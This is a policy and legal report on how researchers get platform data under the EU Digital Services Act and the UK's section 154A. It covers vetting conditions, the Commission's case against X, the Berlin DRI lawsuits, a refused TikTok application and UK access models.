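| Reasons for refusal | The DSC lists the conditions the applicant failed | Often a template, in X's case |
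| Remedy | New application; route to court unclear | Complaint to a coordinator or the Commission; national courts |
| Record | No approval reported by mid-September 2026 | From 4.7% at X (May 2024) to 11 of 13 at TikTok |

A platform that approves a critical researcher risks bad publicity, while one that refuses faces no consequences until a regulator intervenes. A coordinator's incentives are more balanced, but it also has reason to be cautious. If it approves a careless team and the data leak, the failure becomes public, whereas few people hear about a good study that never began. Authorities can also be slow. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 requests across all the member states, which the authorities repeatedly delayed.

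The Irish regulator explains its decisions better than X, whose rejected applicants could only guess why they were turned down. It told Goanta and Iamnitchi, for example, that they had not justified the data and time frames they requested, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal data. They could correct both problems in a new application.

Yet researchers have received more data through the platforms' own vetting than through the coordinators'. The Collaboratory's small sample alone contains 20 approvals. The comparison is somewhat unfair to coordinators, who handle requests for more sensitive data under a procedure that opened two years after X had to comply with Article 40(12). Still, impartial vetting does researchers little good until it leads to approvals.

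### The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for X's treatment of researchers and the rest for its blue checkmarks and advertising archive. Under the decision, X must stop excluding researchers because of their affiliation or location, give them free access without undue delay, let them request larger quotas, and drop its contractual ban on scraping for researchers who qualify.

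The Commission also decided that eligible researchers need no advance permission to scrape, because waiting for it could itself be an undue delay. Marsh and Seiling explain that X can still block a scraper it does not recognise, and the researcher must then prove eligibility. This reverses the usual order: research can begin before the platform checks eligibility, so a slow platform does not delay the study.

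The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 16 July that X had six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out its plan. An external audit will follow. The Board for Digital Services, in which the national coordinators sit, had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures. The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points that X must consider.

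Bekavac and Palmieri point out that the plan promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the phrase, and that it does not stop X from blocking scrapers by technical means. They worry that the auditor will check only whether a form and a revised contract exist, and they note that X replaced the firm that wrote a critical report on its systemic risks. They propose comparing what the API returns with what users see, as their own audit did.

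X's parent company, X.AI Holdings, has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision on eight grounds (EUR-Lex, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press, 2026). A judgment against the Commission on the researcher provisions would weaken its readings of "solely", affiliation and scraping, which researchers seeking data from other platforms now rely on.

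The proceedings against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In preliminary findings published on 24 October 2025, the European Commission said that neither company gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). It was concerned that burdensome procedures and tools left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta rejected the finding (RTÉ, *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*).

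In December 2025 TikTok settled a separate case about its advertising archive by making binding commitments, but the investigation of researcher access continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Matheson's *EU Commission finds platforms addictive design breaches DSA*, which is undated but was written after the settlement, still describes the X decision as the only finding of non-compliance. Neither the Meta nor the TikTok case on researcher access appears to have reached a final decision since. The X case took 17 months from preliminary findings to fine, and at that pace decisions on Meta and TikTok would come around March 2027.

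### The Berlin cases

The Commission's proceedings are too slow to help a study tied to a particular election, so one group of researchers, the Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International (DRI), has sued X twice with help from GFF, a German civil rights organisation. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the two organisations, give the claimants' account in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. DRI also reviews platforms' data access programmes, and in December 2025 it still saw significant barriers (Democracy Reporting International, 2025).

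In the first case, about online discourse and elections in Germany, the Berlin regional court accepted that it could hear the claim but rejected it because DRI had waited too long. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within a month or two. When DRI planned a study of the 2026 Hungarian election, it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

A different judge at the same court then decided that German courts had no jurisdiction. Under EU rules, claimants normally have to sue a company where it is established, which for X means Ireland, and few researchers could afford to sue there. An exception lets people sue elsewhere over a tort (a civil wrong). On 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Berlin treated the denial of data as a tort, accepted the case and ordered X to give DRI free API access without quotas until 30 June.

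The court recognised access to public data as a right that researchers can enforce themselves. X argued that only individuals could be researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court rejected both arguments, noting that the DSA does not define "researcher". An organisation can therefore apply for public data in its own name, whereas only individuals can become vetted researchers. The court also found DRI's security measures adequate and a six-month period around the election proportionate.

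DRI won because an election date made its case urgent. A team studying how recommendations affect teenagers over several years would struggle to show the same urgency and would probably have to bring an ordinary lawsuit. The ruling does not bind other German courts, which may disagree about jurisdiction. Peers found in an October 2026 update that case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court alongside the Commission.

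## The purpose test and which questions get studied

X turned researchers down because it thought their projects went beyond risks in the EU. When researchers ask for non-public data, a coordinator makes that judgement instead. Three of the seven conditions it applies under Article 40(8) of the DSA concern the research itself: its purpose, its need for the data and the publication of its results.

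### What the research must be for

Article 40(4) obliges platforms to give vetted researchers data "for the sole purpose" of research that contributes to "the detection, identification and understanding of systemic risks in the ..." and to assessing how well the platforms' measures against those risks work. Condition (f) of Article 40(8) requires the planned research to serve these purposes. Condition (e) requires its expected results to contribute to them, so a study on a relevant subject can still fail if its method could not answer its question.

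Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* places the access right within the DSA's system for managing risk. Lawmakers hoped independent researchers would produce evidence of possible threats to society and democracy. The EU did not create a general right to do social science with company data, so curiosity about how people behave online is not enough to qualify for access.

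Article 40(4), read literally, would require every study to assess a countermeasure as well as a risk, because it joins the two with "and". The European Commission (2025) writes "and/or" in its answers to researchers' questions. That reading is more sensible, because a platform may not yet have done anything about a newly detected risk. But the Commission's answers are not law, and Coimisiún na Meán keeps the "and" in its summary. Applicants can avoid the problem by adding a question about a measure the platform has already taken.

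The DSA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), covers a wide range of risks. Article 34(1) counts human dignity, media pluralism and consumer protection among the fundamental rights at stake, so a study of whether an online shop steers customers towards overpriced goods could qualify. The article introduces its list of risks with "shall include", which makes the list a minimum for the platforms' own risk assessments. A researcher might argue that an unlisted harm counts too, but fitting the study under a listed one would be safer.

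The DSA does not define what makes a risk "systemic". Platforms must consider severity and probability when they assess their risks, and a coordinator could reasonably do the same. Matheson includes the purpose test among the "inherently complex evaluations" that the Irish regulator must make.

Researchers seem less troubled by the vagueness. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, Marsh (2024) describes working through real cases of potential risk with outside researchers and civil society groups. The participants could describe such cases despite the loose definitions, and many of their difficulties were practical. The exercise shows that researchers can name risks, but it can't show whether coordinators will accept them, because Marsh was writing 15 months before anyone could apply for non-public data.

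### Which data, and how much

Condition (e) also requires the data and the time frames to be necessary for the research and proportionate to it. The DSA defines neither word. In their ordinary legal meanings, data are necessary if the team could not answer its question without them, and proportionate if the value of the answer justifies the intrusion on users and the burden on the platform. Coimisiún na Meán advises applicants to request the least identifiable data, the smallest volume and the shortest retention period sufficient for the research.

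The European Commission gives examples of relevant data in recital 13 of its delegated regulation and expects the list to change over time. The questions in the table illustrate what each kind of data could help answer.

| Data | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Individual users' exposure and engagement histories | Do teenagers who watch one dieting video get more of them? |
| Profile information and relationship networks | Do extremist groups recruit through friends of friends? |
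| Data used to personalise recommendations | Does a feed infer users' religion or health? |
| Cost per click and other advertising prices | Do some parties pay more to reach the same voters? |
| Results of A/B tests | Did the company know that a new feature kept children online later at night? |
| Changelogs of moderation systems | Did the platform relax its rules before an election? |
| Archives of moderated posts and accounts | Does it remove lawful posts more often in minority languages? |
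| Prices, quantities and characteristics of goods | Do unsafe toys return to sale under new names? |

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by narrowing the word to predefined, anonymised sets of numbers. That definition would suit a statistician better than an anthropologist studying how moderators discuss difficult cases. The Commission's list supports a broader meaning, since it includes archives of moderated content and changelogs, which are not just sets of numbers, but it does not include moderators' discussions or internal emails.

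The platforms' data catalogues are supposed to help applicants choose data. Under the delegated regulation, a catalogue should in particular cover data related to the risks the platform identified in its own annual assessment and its measures against them. A platform that overlooks a risk therefore has no reason to list the data that would reveal it. Platforms may also reuse documentation they wrote for advertisers, content creators or app developers.

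Platforms can also change their catalogues at any time without recording what they changed. GESIS, Weller's institute, began saving copies of the pages in January 2026, and by 19 August its *Data Catalogue Monitor* had recorded 655 changes across 25 platforms. It classed 45 of them as significant, but that figure is rough because a small language model helps with the sorting. In one run, the model labelled a moved link to Pornhub's transparency reports as substantive. An applicant who relies on a catalogue entry should keep a dated copy, since the entry may change before the coordinator decides.

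### Results that anyone can read

Under condition (g), applicants must commit to publishing their results free of charge "within a reasonable period" after the research ends. A free preprint or a report on a university website should meet this condition, but an article that only subscribers can read would not be enough by itself. The DSA does not say how long the period is, and a team that waits for a slow journal before releasing anything might exceed it.

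Researchers promise to publish their results, not their data, subject to users' rights under the GDPR. The promise applies even when a team finds no harm, which could mean that fewer studies go unpublished for lack of a striking result, as often happens now.

Enforcement of the promise to publish is weak because a team's access has usually ended by the time its paper is overdue. A coordinator could perhaps count a broken promise against the researcher in a later application.

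Goanta and Iamnitchi expect trouble with peer review and ask whether the DSA should also support forensic investigations that are closer to contract research. Such an investigation would still have to produce something public, but its main readers might be regulators rather than other academics.

### Trying the test on four questions

Suppose a team wants to know whether hidden payments to influencers changed what voters saw before an election. This purpose clearly qualifies, since Article 34(1) lists negative effects on electoral processes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) specifically address measures against election risks, so the team can assess those measures as well.

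Necessity is harder to show. The team would have to explain why it needs each dataset, and why it needs the campaign weeks plus a quiet period for comparison rather than two full years. It should also propose to measure exposure rather than the effect on the result, because platform data can show who saw a video but not how they voted. An application that promises to measure the effect risks refusal.

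Studies of platforms' benefits are harder to fit within the purpose test. Economists who want to know whether LinkedIn helps unemployed people find work are not studying a risk and should expect a refusal. They could instead ask whether LinkedIn shows women fewer well-paid vacancies than men. That question concerns discrimination, and the economists would also learn something about who benefits. A study that tests for negative effects on teenagers' well-being must allow for positive ones, and it still serves the required purpose if it finds only positive effects.

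Studies of countermeasures can also qualify, because Article 40(4) covers the "impacts" of those measures. If a rule against health misinformation also removed useful advice from patients' support groups, that loss would be one of the rule's impacts.

Exploratory research fits the purpose, because "detection" must include looking for risks that nobody has described yet, but it is harder to show that the data requested is necessary. For example, a team might suspect that something about Instagram harms sleep and want to search a large dataset for the cause. It cannot show that it needs every field, and applicants are advised to request as little data as possible. If the team finds an unexpected pattern, following it up may count as a new project, which requires a new application.

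The team could first request hourly notification counts for a small sample, stating in advance which results would justify more data, and then apply again. Two applications at 80 working days each would take 32 weeks even if the coordinator met both deadlines. The team could start sooner by exploring public data or data that users donate from their own accounts, then applying for non-public data with a specific hypothesis.

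A research question fails the purpose test if it concerns a risk that exists only outside the EU. A researcher in São Paulo can become a vetted researcher to study how TikTok affects voters in Lisbon, but not how it affects voters in São Paulo. Researchers may still request non-EU data if they explain why they need it to study a risk in the EU, according to Coimisiún na Meán's 2025 survey report. For example, a team could use Brazilian posts as a comparison to study whether TikTok misses more hate speech in European Portuguese than in Brazilian Portuguese.

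It is less clear what happens when a project has separate European and Brazilian parts. In its decision against X, the Commission rejected the view that the whole project must concern only EU risks, but that decision concerned public data. Coordinators might take the same approach to "sole purpose" in Article 40(4), although Coimisiún na Meán expects applicants to show that their research is "solely" about a systemic risk. The team could fund the Brazilian part separately and run it on other data.

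CELE, the Argentine centre, objects that the purpose test narrows the range of possible research. It also expects applicants to stretch the definitions of the risks to obtain more data. If they do, overviews on the portal may describe research on European risks when the team is really interested in something else.

### What researchers planned to request

Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) is the best evidence of what researchers wanted before the portal opened. The regulator sent the survey through research networks, asked people to pass it on, and collected 116 responses between March and May 2025. Of the respondents, 82% worked at academic institutions and 12% at NGOs. More than a quarter were in Ireland, so the sample leans towards people the regulator could easily reach. The regulator describes its findings on demand as indicative.

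Of the 116, 103 planned to apply within the first year. They expected to submit 602 applications, nearly six each, partly because each service requires a separate application. They planned to file 448 within six months, 317 of them for services established in Ireland. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X attracted the most interest.

The respondents could choose several types of data:

| Data they expected to request | Share of respondents |
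|---|---|
| Anonymous data about individuals | 57% |
| Platform systems or governance | 55% |
| Pseudonymised data about individuals | 53% |
| Aggregated or summary statistics | 45% |
| Advertising and monetisation | 36% |
| Directly identifiable personal data | 34% |

They expected modest security. Two thirds hoped to use an API, and 61% hoped to have the files sent to their own organisation's servers. Only a third expected to use a secure environment run by the platform, and a third expected to use one run by somebody else. Since more than half wanted individual records that count as personal data, many would probably find the coordinator's conditions stricter than they had planned for.

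When asked for the main risk they would study, 42% of respondents chose civic discourse, elections and public security, and 19% chose fundamental rights. Public health and minors together had 8%, illegal content 7%, gender-based violence 6%, and physical and mental well-being 3%. These figures probably understate interest in the less popular risks, because respondents could choose only one. A study of threats against women candidates, for example, would count under either elections or gender-based violence.

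### The refused TikTok application

The only refusal that applicants have described in detail concerned elections, the most popular subject in the survey. The applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, were two computer scientists and a legal scholar. Two of the three had joined a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work in practice, so probably few other applicants were better informed.

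Their study of paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election had three aims:

- to measure the risks from political content that earned money through influencer marketing and live streams;
- to examine how openly people disclosed such payments;
- to analyse how TikTok and its users applied and understood the platform's rules.

They asked for public posts under particular hashtags and from particular accounts. Their request for non-public data covered reported content, moderation guidelines, and reshares that TikTok tracks outside its service.

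The team applied on 28 October 2025, and Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The last column below lists suggested additions for a new application. The regulator did not prescribe them.

| Condition | The regulator's objection | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Supporting documents in a language it does not accept | Translations |
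| Independence | Too little explanation | A statement from each member on grants, paid work and shares |
| Security and confidentiality | Too little proof | Named systems, account holders and a deletion date |
| Necessity and proportionality | Data and time frames not justified well enough | A reason for each dataset and each date |
| Publication | Unclear what the team would publish without exposing personal data | A list of planned tables and a minimum group size |

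The two remaining conditions were disclosure of funding and the purpose of the research. The regulator evidently accepted that paid political content can be a systemic risk, or at least did not refuse the application on that ground. Disagreeing would have been hard, because the Commission had opened an investigation in December 2024 into TikTok's handling of election risks.

One case is little evidence of how coordinators will treat less familiar risks. But it shows that an application on an acceptable subject can still fail because it doesn't adequately justify the data it requests.

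MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator published guidance the day after the refusal, covering the criteria, the process and its expectations for security and proportionality.

### How many have applied

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission described them as still under assessment, so the figure may exclude applications already refused or withdrawn. There was still no approval in mid-September, and therefore no reasoned request, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's lecture.

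The 116 researchers surveyed had planned 448 applications for the first six months. Over nearly seven months, the coordinators received about a ninth as many from the whole research community.

The difference could arise partly because saying yes in a survey takes almost no effort, whereas preparing an application requires work from a university's lawyers and security staff. Some people probably waited to see how the first applicants fared. Others may have lacked money, since only 16% of the survey's respondents had full funding for their planned applications and 21% had none. Nobody has surveyed the people who planned to apply and then did not, so how much each reason mattered is unknown.

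The subjects may have shifted too. The Commission reported that the 49 applications mostly concerned social media and focused on risks such as the spread of illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. It did not mention elections, which 42% of the survey's respondents had chosen as their main subject. But the Commission gave only examples, without counts, and its headings differ from the survey's, so election studies may well be among the 49. Article 34(1) does not list advertising transparency or AI features as risks, so an applicant who studies them must name the harm they might cause.

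### How vetting could shape the research

Vetting can change which questions get studied without anyone rejecting a question. Bruns's notes on a conference talk describe limits that researchers negotiate while preparing an application, during vetting and when analysing the data. Many claims about these effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Stage | Possible effect | Evidence |
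|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Well-resourced teams come forward, others don't | Good evidence of the obstacles; none on who gave up |
| Which platforms they choose | Social media get more attention than search engines and shops | The survey and the first 49 applications agree |
| What they dare to ask | Applicants avoid sensitive topics or choose safe ones | Many report fear; one known case of tailoring, for public data |
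| What coordinators approve | Familiar risks and small datasets do better | Conjecture, with no approvals to examine |
| What teams can publish | Sensitive findings stay vague or unpublished | One application failed this condition; the rest is conjecture |

Funding is the best-documented obstacle. In the survey, 58% of respondents expected trouble securing stable funding, 47% were concerned about the application process and 33% lacked infrastructure or legal support. Most respondents belonged to institutions with an ethics committee and technical specialists, so these figures probably understate the difficulties for researchers at poorer institutions. A summary of *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* adds that researchers need funding to get data and data to get funding, which affects early-career researchers most.

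Of the respondents, 43% also saw possible legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying large platforms as a barrier, and 23% had the same worry about their topic. The fear is reasonable, since X had sued civil society researchers, but 89% of the same respondents still planned to apply. The survey did not cover whether anyone had dropped or softened a research question. The closest evidence comes from the researcher who wrote a proposal on election misinformation that X could not easily reject, but that was a request for public data, and X itself decided whether to grant it.

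The preference for social media predates Article 40, so vetting can't be its only cause. Weller pointed out that researchers know much less about the data structures of search engines. A convincing application is easier to write about a service that hundreds of earlier papers have described, which could reinforce the imbalance. We won't know whether it does until coordinators start approving applications.

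It will be hard to find out whether coordinators favour some subjects, because the portal will show only successful requests. Article 40(11) requires coordinators to tell the European Board for Digital Services the names of vetted researchers and the purposes of their research, but not the purposes they turned down. Nobody will be able to compare approval rates for studies of elections and studies of children using these records. Coordinators could easily fix this by publishing the topic, platform and failed conditions of each refused application, without the applicants' names.

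The purpose test will almost certainly tilt research towards harms. This may balance the literature more than it distorts it, because companies have their own reasons to fund and publish studies of benefits. But a regulator that reads only about harms may underestimate what users would lose under a new rule.

Any judgement about these effects should also take into account the gaps in existing research. Weller noted that this research mainly covers the most active and visible users, because APIs return posts and comments. If coordinators approve requests for exposure histories, researchers could study the majority of users, who watch but rarely post, at scale for the first time.

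### Can anyone justify data they have never seen?

A common complaint is that applicants must prove they need data that only the platform has seen. Weller told researchers they would have to imagine what a platform collects, and recommended Jeff Allen's work at the Integrity Institute mapping the kinds of data platforms hold internally.

The strong form of this complaint is wrong, because the research question determines what kind of data is necessary. Researchers who want to know what teenagers see need a record of what teenagers saw, and they can work that out without inspecting the database. The Commission's examples also show applicants what kinds of data to expect. In the Irish survey, 55% planned to request information about platforms' systems or governance, most of which outsiders can't see. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team named the data it wanted but had difficulty justifying the choice.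 The team has not published enough of the decision to show whether seeing the data first would have helped.

Proportionality is especially hard to show without knowing what data a platform holds. Applicants have to show that no smaller or less sensitive dataset would do, but may not know whether the platform already calculates weekly totals or deletes its logs after 90 days. They also cannot know which A/B tests a company ran, so they cannot say which ones matter. A request for "all tests of notifications since 2023" sounds excessive even if there were only four.

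The rules give some help to applicants who don't know what data a platform holds. Under Article 8(c) of the delegated regulation, applicants must describe specific attributes of the data only "where possible". Each platform must also name a contact point for information and support on the access process. Applicants can ask the contact point whether a dataset exists, but the company then learns what they are investigating.

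Wrong guesses about what data a platform holds also matter less once the coordinator has issued a reasoned request, because a platform that lacks the data must propose a substitute. During vetting, the same mistake may lead to a refusal, because nobody from the platform is there to point out a better dataset.

The best remedy would be catalogues that list the fields, the period covered and the number of users in each dataset. Until platforms provide them, coordinators could accept an explanation at the level of a data type and ask the platform to settle the details. The Coimisiún na Meán guidance for applicants says that a catalogue does not limit what they may request. To be consistent with this, coordinators would not expect more precision from researchers than the catalogues allow.

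### The applicants' case for a heavy burden of proof

Goanta and Iamnitchi defend strict vetting, although they have more reason than most to object to it. They say the Article 40 procedure has "an incredibly high burden of proof", which they think reflects the seriousness of the request.

Their main reason is that data for research on systemic risks can reveal the weak points of European society, such as how to sway an election or reach vulnerable people. They think this may be the most sensitive research anyone can do with social media data. Even before the refusal, they were reluctant to treat the new right as a source of novel datasets for papers in top journals. They write that they might contest the burden as researchers when it obstructs them, but as citizens they would be disappointed if such access came without strict safeguards.

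They also emphasise that the decision is a legal one. Grant reviewers can back a promising team and trust it to work out the details, but a coordinator's approval with thin reasons would be easy to challenge in court. An early defeat could discourage coordinators from approving difficult applications, so well-documented applications protect later applicants too.

The argument from sensitivity is convincing for exposure histories, but Goanta and Iamnitchi's application covered very different kinds of data. Reported posts can identify the people who wrote them and perhaps those who complained. TikTok's moderation guidelines don't describe any users. They may contain trade secrets or help people evade the rules, but a controlled reading room could deal with both problems. Article 40(8)(d) already ties the security requirements to the data in each request, and coordinators could scale the rest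 of the burden in the same way.

A strict test should also refuse applications for good reasons. Requiring a team to justify every month of data protects users, but refusing a team because of the language of an employment document protects no one. The regulator could have asked for a translation, since Irish law lets it request further information before deciding.

Teams can reduce the burden by splitting their requests. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team could have filed one application for the guidelines alone. It would have involved no personal data, so the team would have had little to prove about privacy. The regulator would have had a simpler case to decide but one more application to process.

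## The United Kingdom: a power whose rules are still unwritten

Since 2025 UK ministers have had the power to make online services give data to independent researchers, but they have not yet decided who qualifies, who will vet applicants or which services must comply. Researchers in the UK therefore have nobody to apply to and no published conditions like those that Goanta and Iamnitchi's team failed to meet.

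### What section 154A allows

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes social media, search and pornography services responsible for protecting their users. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added section 154A, which lets the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, make regulations requiring these "regulated services" to provide information for independent research into online safety matters. Section 154A has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but the minister does not have to make regulations and there is no deadline for doing so. Until regulations exist, researchers have no right to any data.

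The regulations may cover:

- how researchers apply, and the grounds for deciding applications;
- "researcher access notices", the counterpart of the EU's reasoned requests;
- the form of the data and the safeguards for handling them;
- fees for applicants and for services;
- enforcement, including inspections, fines and criminal offences;
- appeals.

They may also give the work to "an appropriate person", meaning Ofcom or anyone else the minister considers suitable. The regulations could create a new body for the purpose.

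Unlike the DSA's access right, section 154A has no minimum number of users. It could cover a forum of a few thousand people who encourage one another to self-harm, which is far too small for Article 40. Ministers may limit the regulations to certain kinds of service, and they will probably exempt most small ones. The lawyer Graham Smith (2026) reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that critics already complain that the Act has a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums.

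The range of permitted research topics may be narrower than in the EU. "Online safety matters" are those to which Ofcom's online safety functions relate, mostly illegal content and the protection of children. A study of self-harm videos in teenagers' feeds clearly fits. The Romanian election study, on hidden payments to influencers, would fit less easily because the Online Safety Act has no general category for harm to elections. Researchers would have to link the payments to an offence such as foreign interference, or to one of Ofcom's few relevant functions under older communications law.

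Section 154A sets only two limits on what services must hand over. Regulations may not require them to disclose legally privileged material or to process personal data in breach of data protection law. The second limit is weakened because anyone judging whether there is a breach must take the new duty into account. A service therefore could not refuse simply because it had no legal ground for sharing the data, since the duty would provide one. Section 154A does not mention trade secrets, which are a ground for amending a request under the DSA, so ministers would have to add any protection for them.

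Before making regulations, the minister must consult Ofcom, the Information Commissioner (the data protection regulator) and representatives of services and researchers. Consultation held before the 2025 Act passed can count towards this requirement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set of regulations, while later sets take effect unless either House objects.

### "Other than on behalf of a provider"

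Section 154A has a single rule about who the researcher may be. Research is independent if it is "carried out other than on behalf of a provider of a regulated service". The rule does not require a university post, a non-profit employer, disclosure of funding or freedom from commercial interests.

Kogan would have passed this test, because Cambridge Analytica ran no social network or search engine, so his work for it was not on behalf of a provider. An official could have stopped him only by finding that psychological profiles of voters were unrelated to online safety.

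The table applies the rule to four other applicants and compares the likely results with those for non-public data in the EU.

| Applicant | Section 154A as it stands | EU vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant whom Snapchat's owner hires to study TikTok | Not independent | Refused on affiliation and commercial interests |
| Bank that advertises on Facebook and wants to study scam advertisements | Independent | Refused on affiliation and probably on commercial interests |
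| Newspaper journalist | Independent | Refused unless a research organisation also takes them on |
| Think tank with corporate donors | Independent, unless a provider commissioned the study | Possible under recital 97 of the DSA; must disclose the project's funding |

The consultant's research does not count as independent because the rule covers research for "a" provider, not just the one under study. But the test depends on who the research is for, not on the researcher's other work. If the same consultant also held a university post and studied TikTok for the university, the study would count as independent, even if Snapchat's owner paid half the consultant's income. Research for a data broker would usually count too, because data brokers do not usually provide regulated services.

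The example of the bank supports a broad eligibility rule. Fraud falls within the Online Safety Act, and a bank knows which advertisements led its customers to lose money. It also has a commercial interest in cheaper and safer advertising, and might like to see what its competitors pay. The UK could admit the bank but withhold advertising prices, whereas the EU's affiliation test excludes the bank entirely.

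For the think tank, the answer depends on what "on behalf of" means. A report that Google orders and pays for is research on Google's behalf. An unrestricted donation from Google probably doesn't make the think tank's later work Google's research, and section 154A would not require anyone to mention the donation.

The rule can also exclude organisations it was surely not aimed at. A children's charity that runs a peer-support forum may itself be the provider of a regulated service. Taken literally, the rule counts the charity's own research as done on behalf of a provider, even if it criticises TikTok. Ministers cannot correct this through regulations, because the definition is in the Act. The charity would have to let a university lead the study.

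Ofcom's *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025) applied Parliament's earlier, slightly different definition in section 162 of the Online Safety Act, which covers research "on behalf of a person other than a provider". An academic working for both a university and Meta arguably met that definition, because the university is not a provider. The new wording makes it harder to count such a joint study as independent.

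Ministers can add conditions to the rule, because regulations can be limited to "specified descriptions" of researchers. They could adopt all the EU's conditions or admit only people with a certain qualification. The definition of independence therefore sets the widest group that could qualify, and the regulations will decide who within that group does.

### Ofcom's three options

Ofcom's report was meant to inform that choice. The regulator received 39 responses to a call for evidence that ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and held seven roundtables. It presented the report to Parliament in July 2025.

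Ofcom found that services had withdrawn research tools, that researchers faced greater legal risk if they scraped pages instead, and that services and researchers did not trust each other. Researchers complained that the information they got was late, inconsistent or too general. They argued that understanding harm requires data about individuals, which also raise the most serious privacy and business concerns. Ofcom warned that access schemes with high barriers to entry could exclude smaller organisations.

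Its three options are "Clarify existing legal rules", "Create new duties, enforced by a backstop regulator" and "Enable and manage access via independent intermediary". The intermediary option has three versions, so there are five models to compare.

| Model | Who vets researchers | What they could reach | Nearest EU equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer legal rules | Nobody | Public data, and data that users donate | The Commission's ruling that X must allow scraping |
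| New duties on services | The services | Types of data that the law specifies | Article 40(12) |
| Direct access intermediary | The intermediary | Much the same types | None |
| Notice to service intermediary | The intermediary | Specific datasets, public or private | Article 40(4) |
| Repository intermediary | The intermediary | Data that it hosts or provides through its own interface | None |

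Under the new duties, services would accredit researchers and run their own appeals, and a regulator would only enforce the duties. Ofcom saw that this would save the cost of an intermediary but make disputes harder to resolve. Five months after the report reached Parliament, the Commission's decision against X documented a service refusing applicants for reasons that weren't in the law, which can happen when services vet their own critics. The UK could still choose this option, but it would need to set the eligibility criteria in law and give a regulator the power to overturn individual refusals.

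The notice to service model is close to the EU's procedure for non-public data, but Ofcom suggests that the intermediary and the service could assess proposals together and offer alternatives to requests they turn down. Someone who knows the data could then point to a better dataset during vetting, which the EU's procedure does not allow. However, the service would also learn about the research earlier and have a say in whether it goes ahead. A safer rule would let the service comment on the data but not on the applicant.

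Ofcom did not choose between the options. It concluded that researchers' needs vary too much for any one model, and that ministers could combine several. It also doubted whether any existing authority, which would include Ofcom, has the skills to be the intermediary.

### The Taskforce's layered approach

The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce has taken a clearer position. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded research programme, set it up in July 2025 to argue for better access, so it is an advocate for researchers. Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* nevertheless describes the group's conclusions as independent of the programme. The taskforce's chairs are Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist who studies adolescents' mental health, and Katharine Dommett, a professor of digital politics at Sheffield.

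*Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026) is an interim call for action published in June. One of its examples is Born in Bradford, a long-running health study that asks children how much time they spend online each day. Their answers don't show what they see online. The study team would like children to donate their own data, but depends on platforms to make that practical.

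Ofcom offered a social media data repository as one possible model, so the interim report goes too far where it states that Ofcom had "recommended" such repositories. The Taskforce itself does recommend a repository for accredited researchers, along with an intermediary to manage accreditation and a formal right to request data.

The Taskforce would give that right to "accredited UK researchers". If ministers took the phrase literally, a researcher in Ohio could apply for data about EU users but not British ones. Section 154A does not require such a limit, and X lost in the EU over a similar one.

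The final report came out on 9 September 2026. According to the summary by Gardener (2026), in *Final report*, it recommends three routes that would work alongside one another:

- **Scraping in the public interest.** Regulators would clarify what the law already allows researchers to collect from public pages.
- **Data donation.** Users would give researchers copies of their own data, through a more standardised process.
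- **A statutory intermediary.** An independent organisation would help manage accreditation, data governance and secure access.

The Taskforce also wants platforms to keep providing APIs, particularly for research that needs data in real time.

Boutopoulou, the final report's lead author, says that guidance on scraping could come soon and a statutory "safe harbour", protecting researchers from legal action, somewhat later. The intermediary would take longest because its governance, funding and technical design have to be settled first. The report also proposes a legal defence fund for researchers whom platforms threaten or sue.

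The layers would make eligibility matter less for much of the research. Users agree to donate their data, and anyone can view a public page without a permit. Only the intermediary would handle records of people who had not agreed to take part, so only it would need vetting as strict as the EU's. The safe harbour would still raise a milder eligibility question, because the law would have to distinguish a researcher who scrapes in the public interest from a company that scrapes to train a model or sell profiles.

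### Accredited researchers and the Five Safes

The UK already vets people who want to study sensitive records, and the Taskforce's word "accredited" echoes that system. The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows public authorities to share de-identified data for research. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, accredits the people, the projects and the facilities that process the data.

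To become an accredited researcher, a person needs a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or about three years of quantitative research experience. They must also take a course on handling data safely, pass a test and sign a declaration. Their name then goes on a public register, and accreditation lasts five years. People without enough experience can apply for provisional status and work under supervision. The scheme doesn't require a university post, so staff of charities and companies can qualify if their project serves the public good.

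A panel separately reviews each project, including its ethics and public benefit. Approved researchers usually work in a secure environment, where staff check every table before releasing it.

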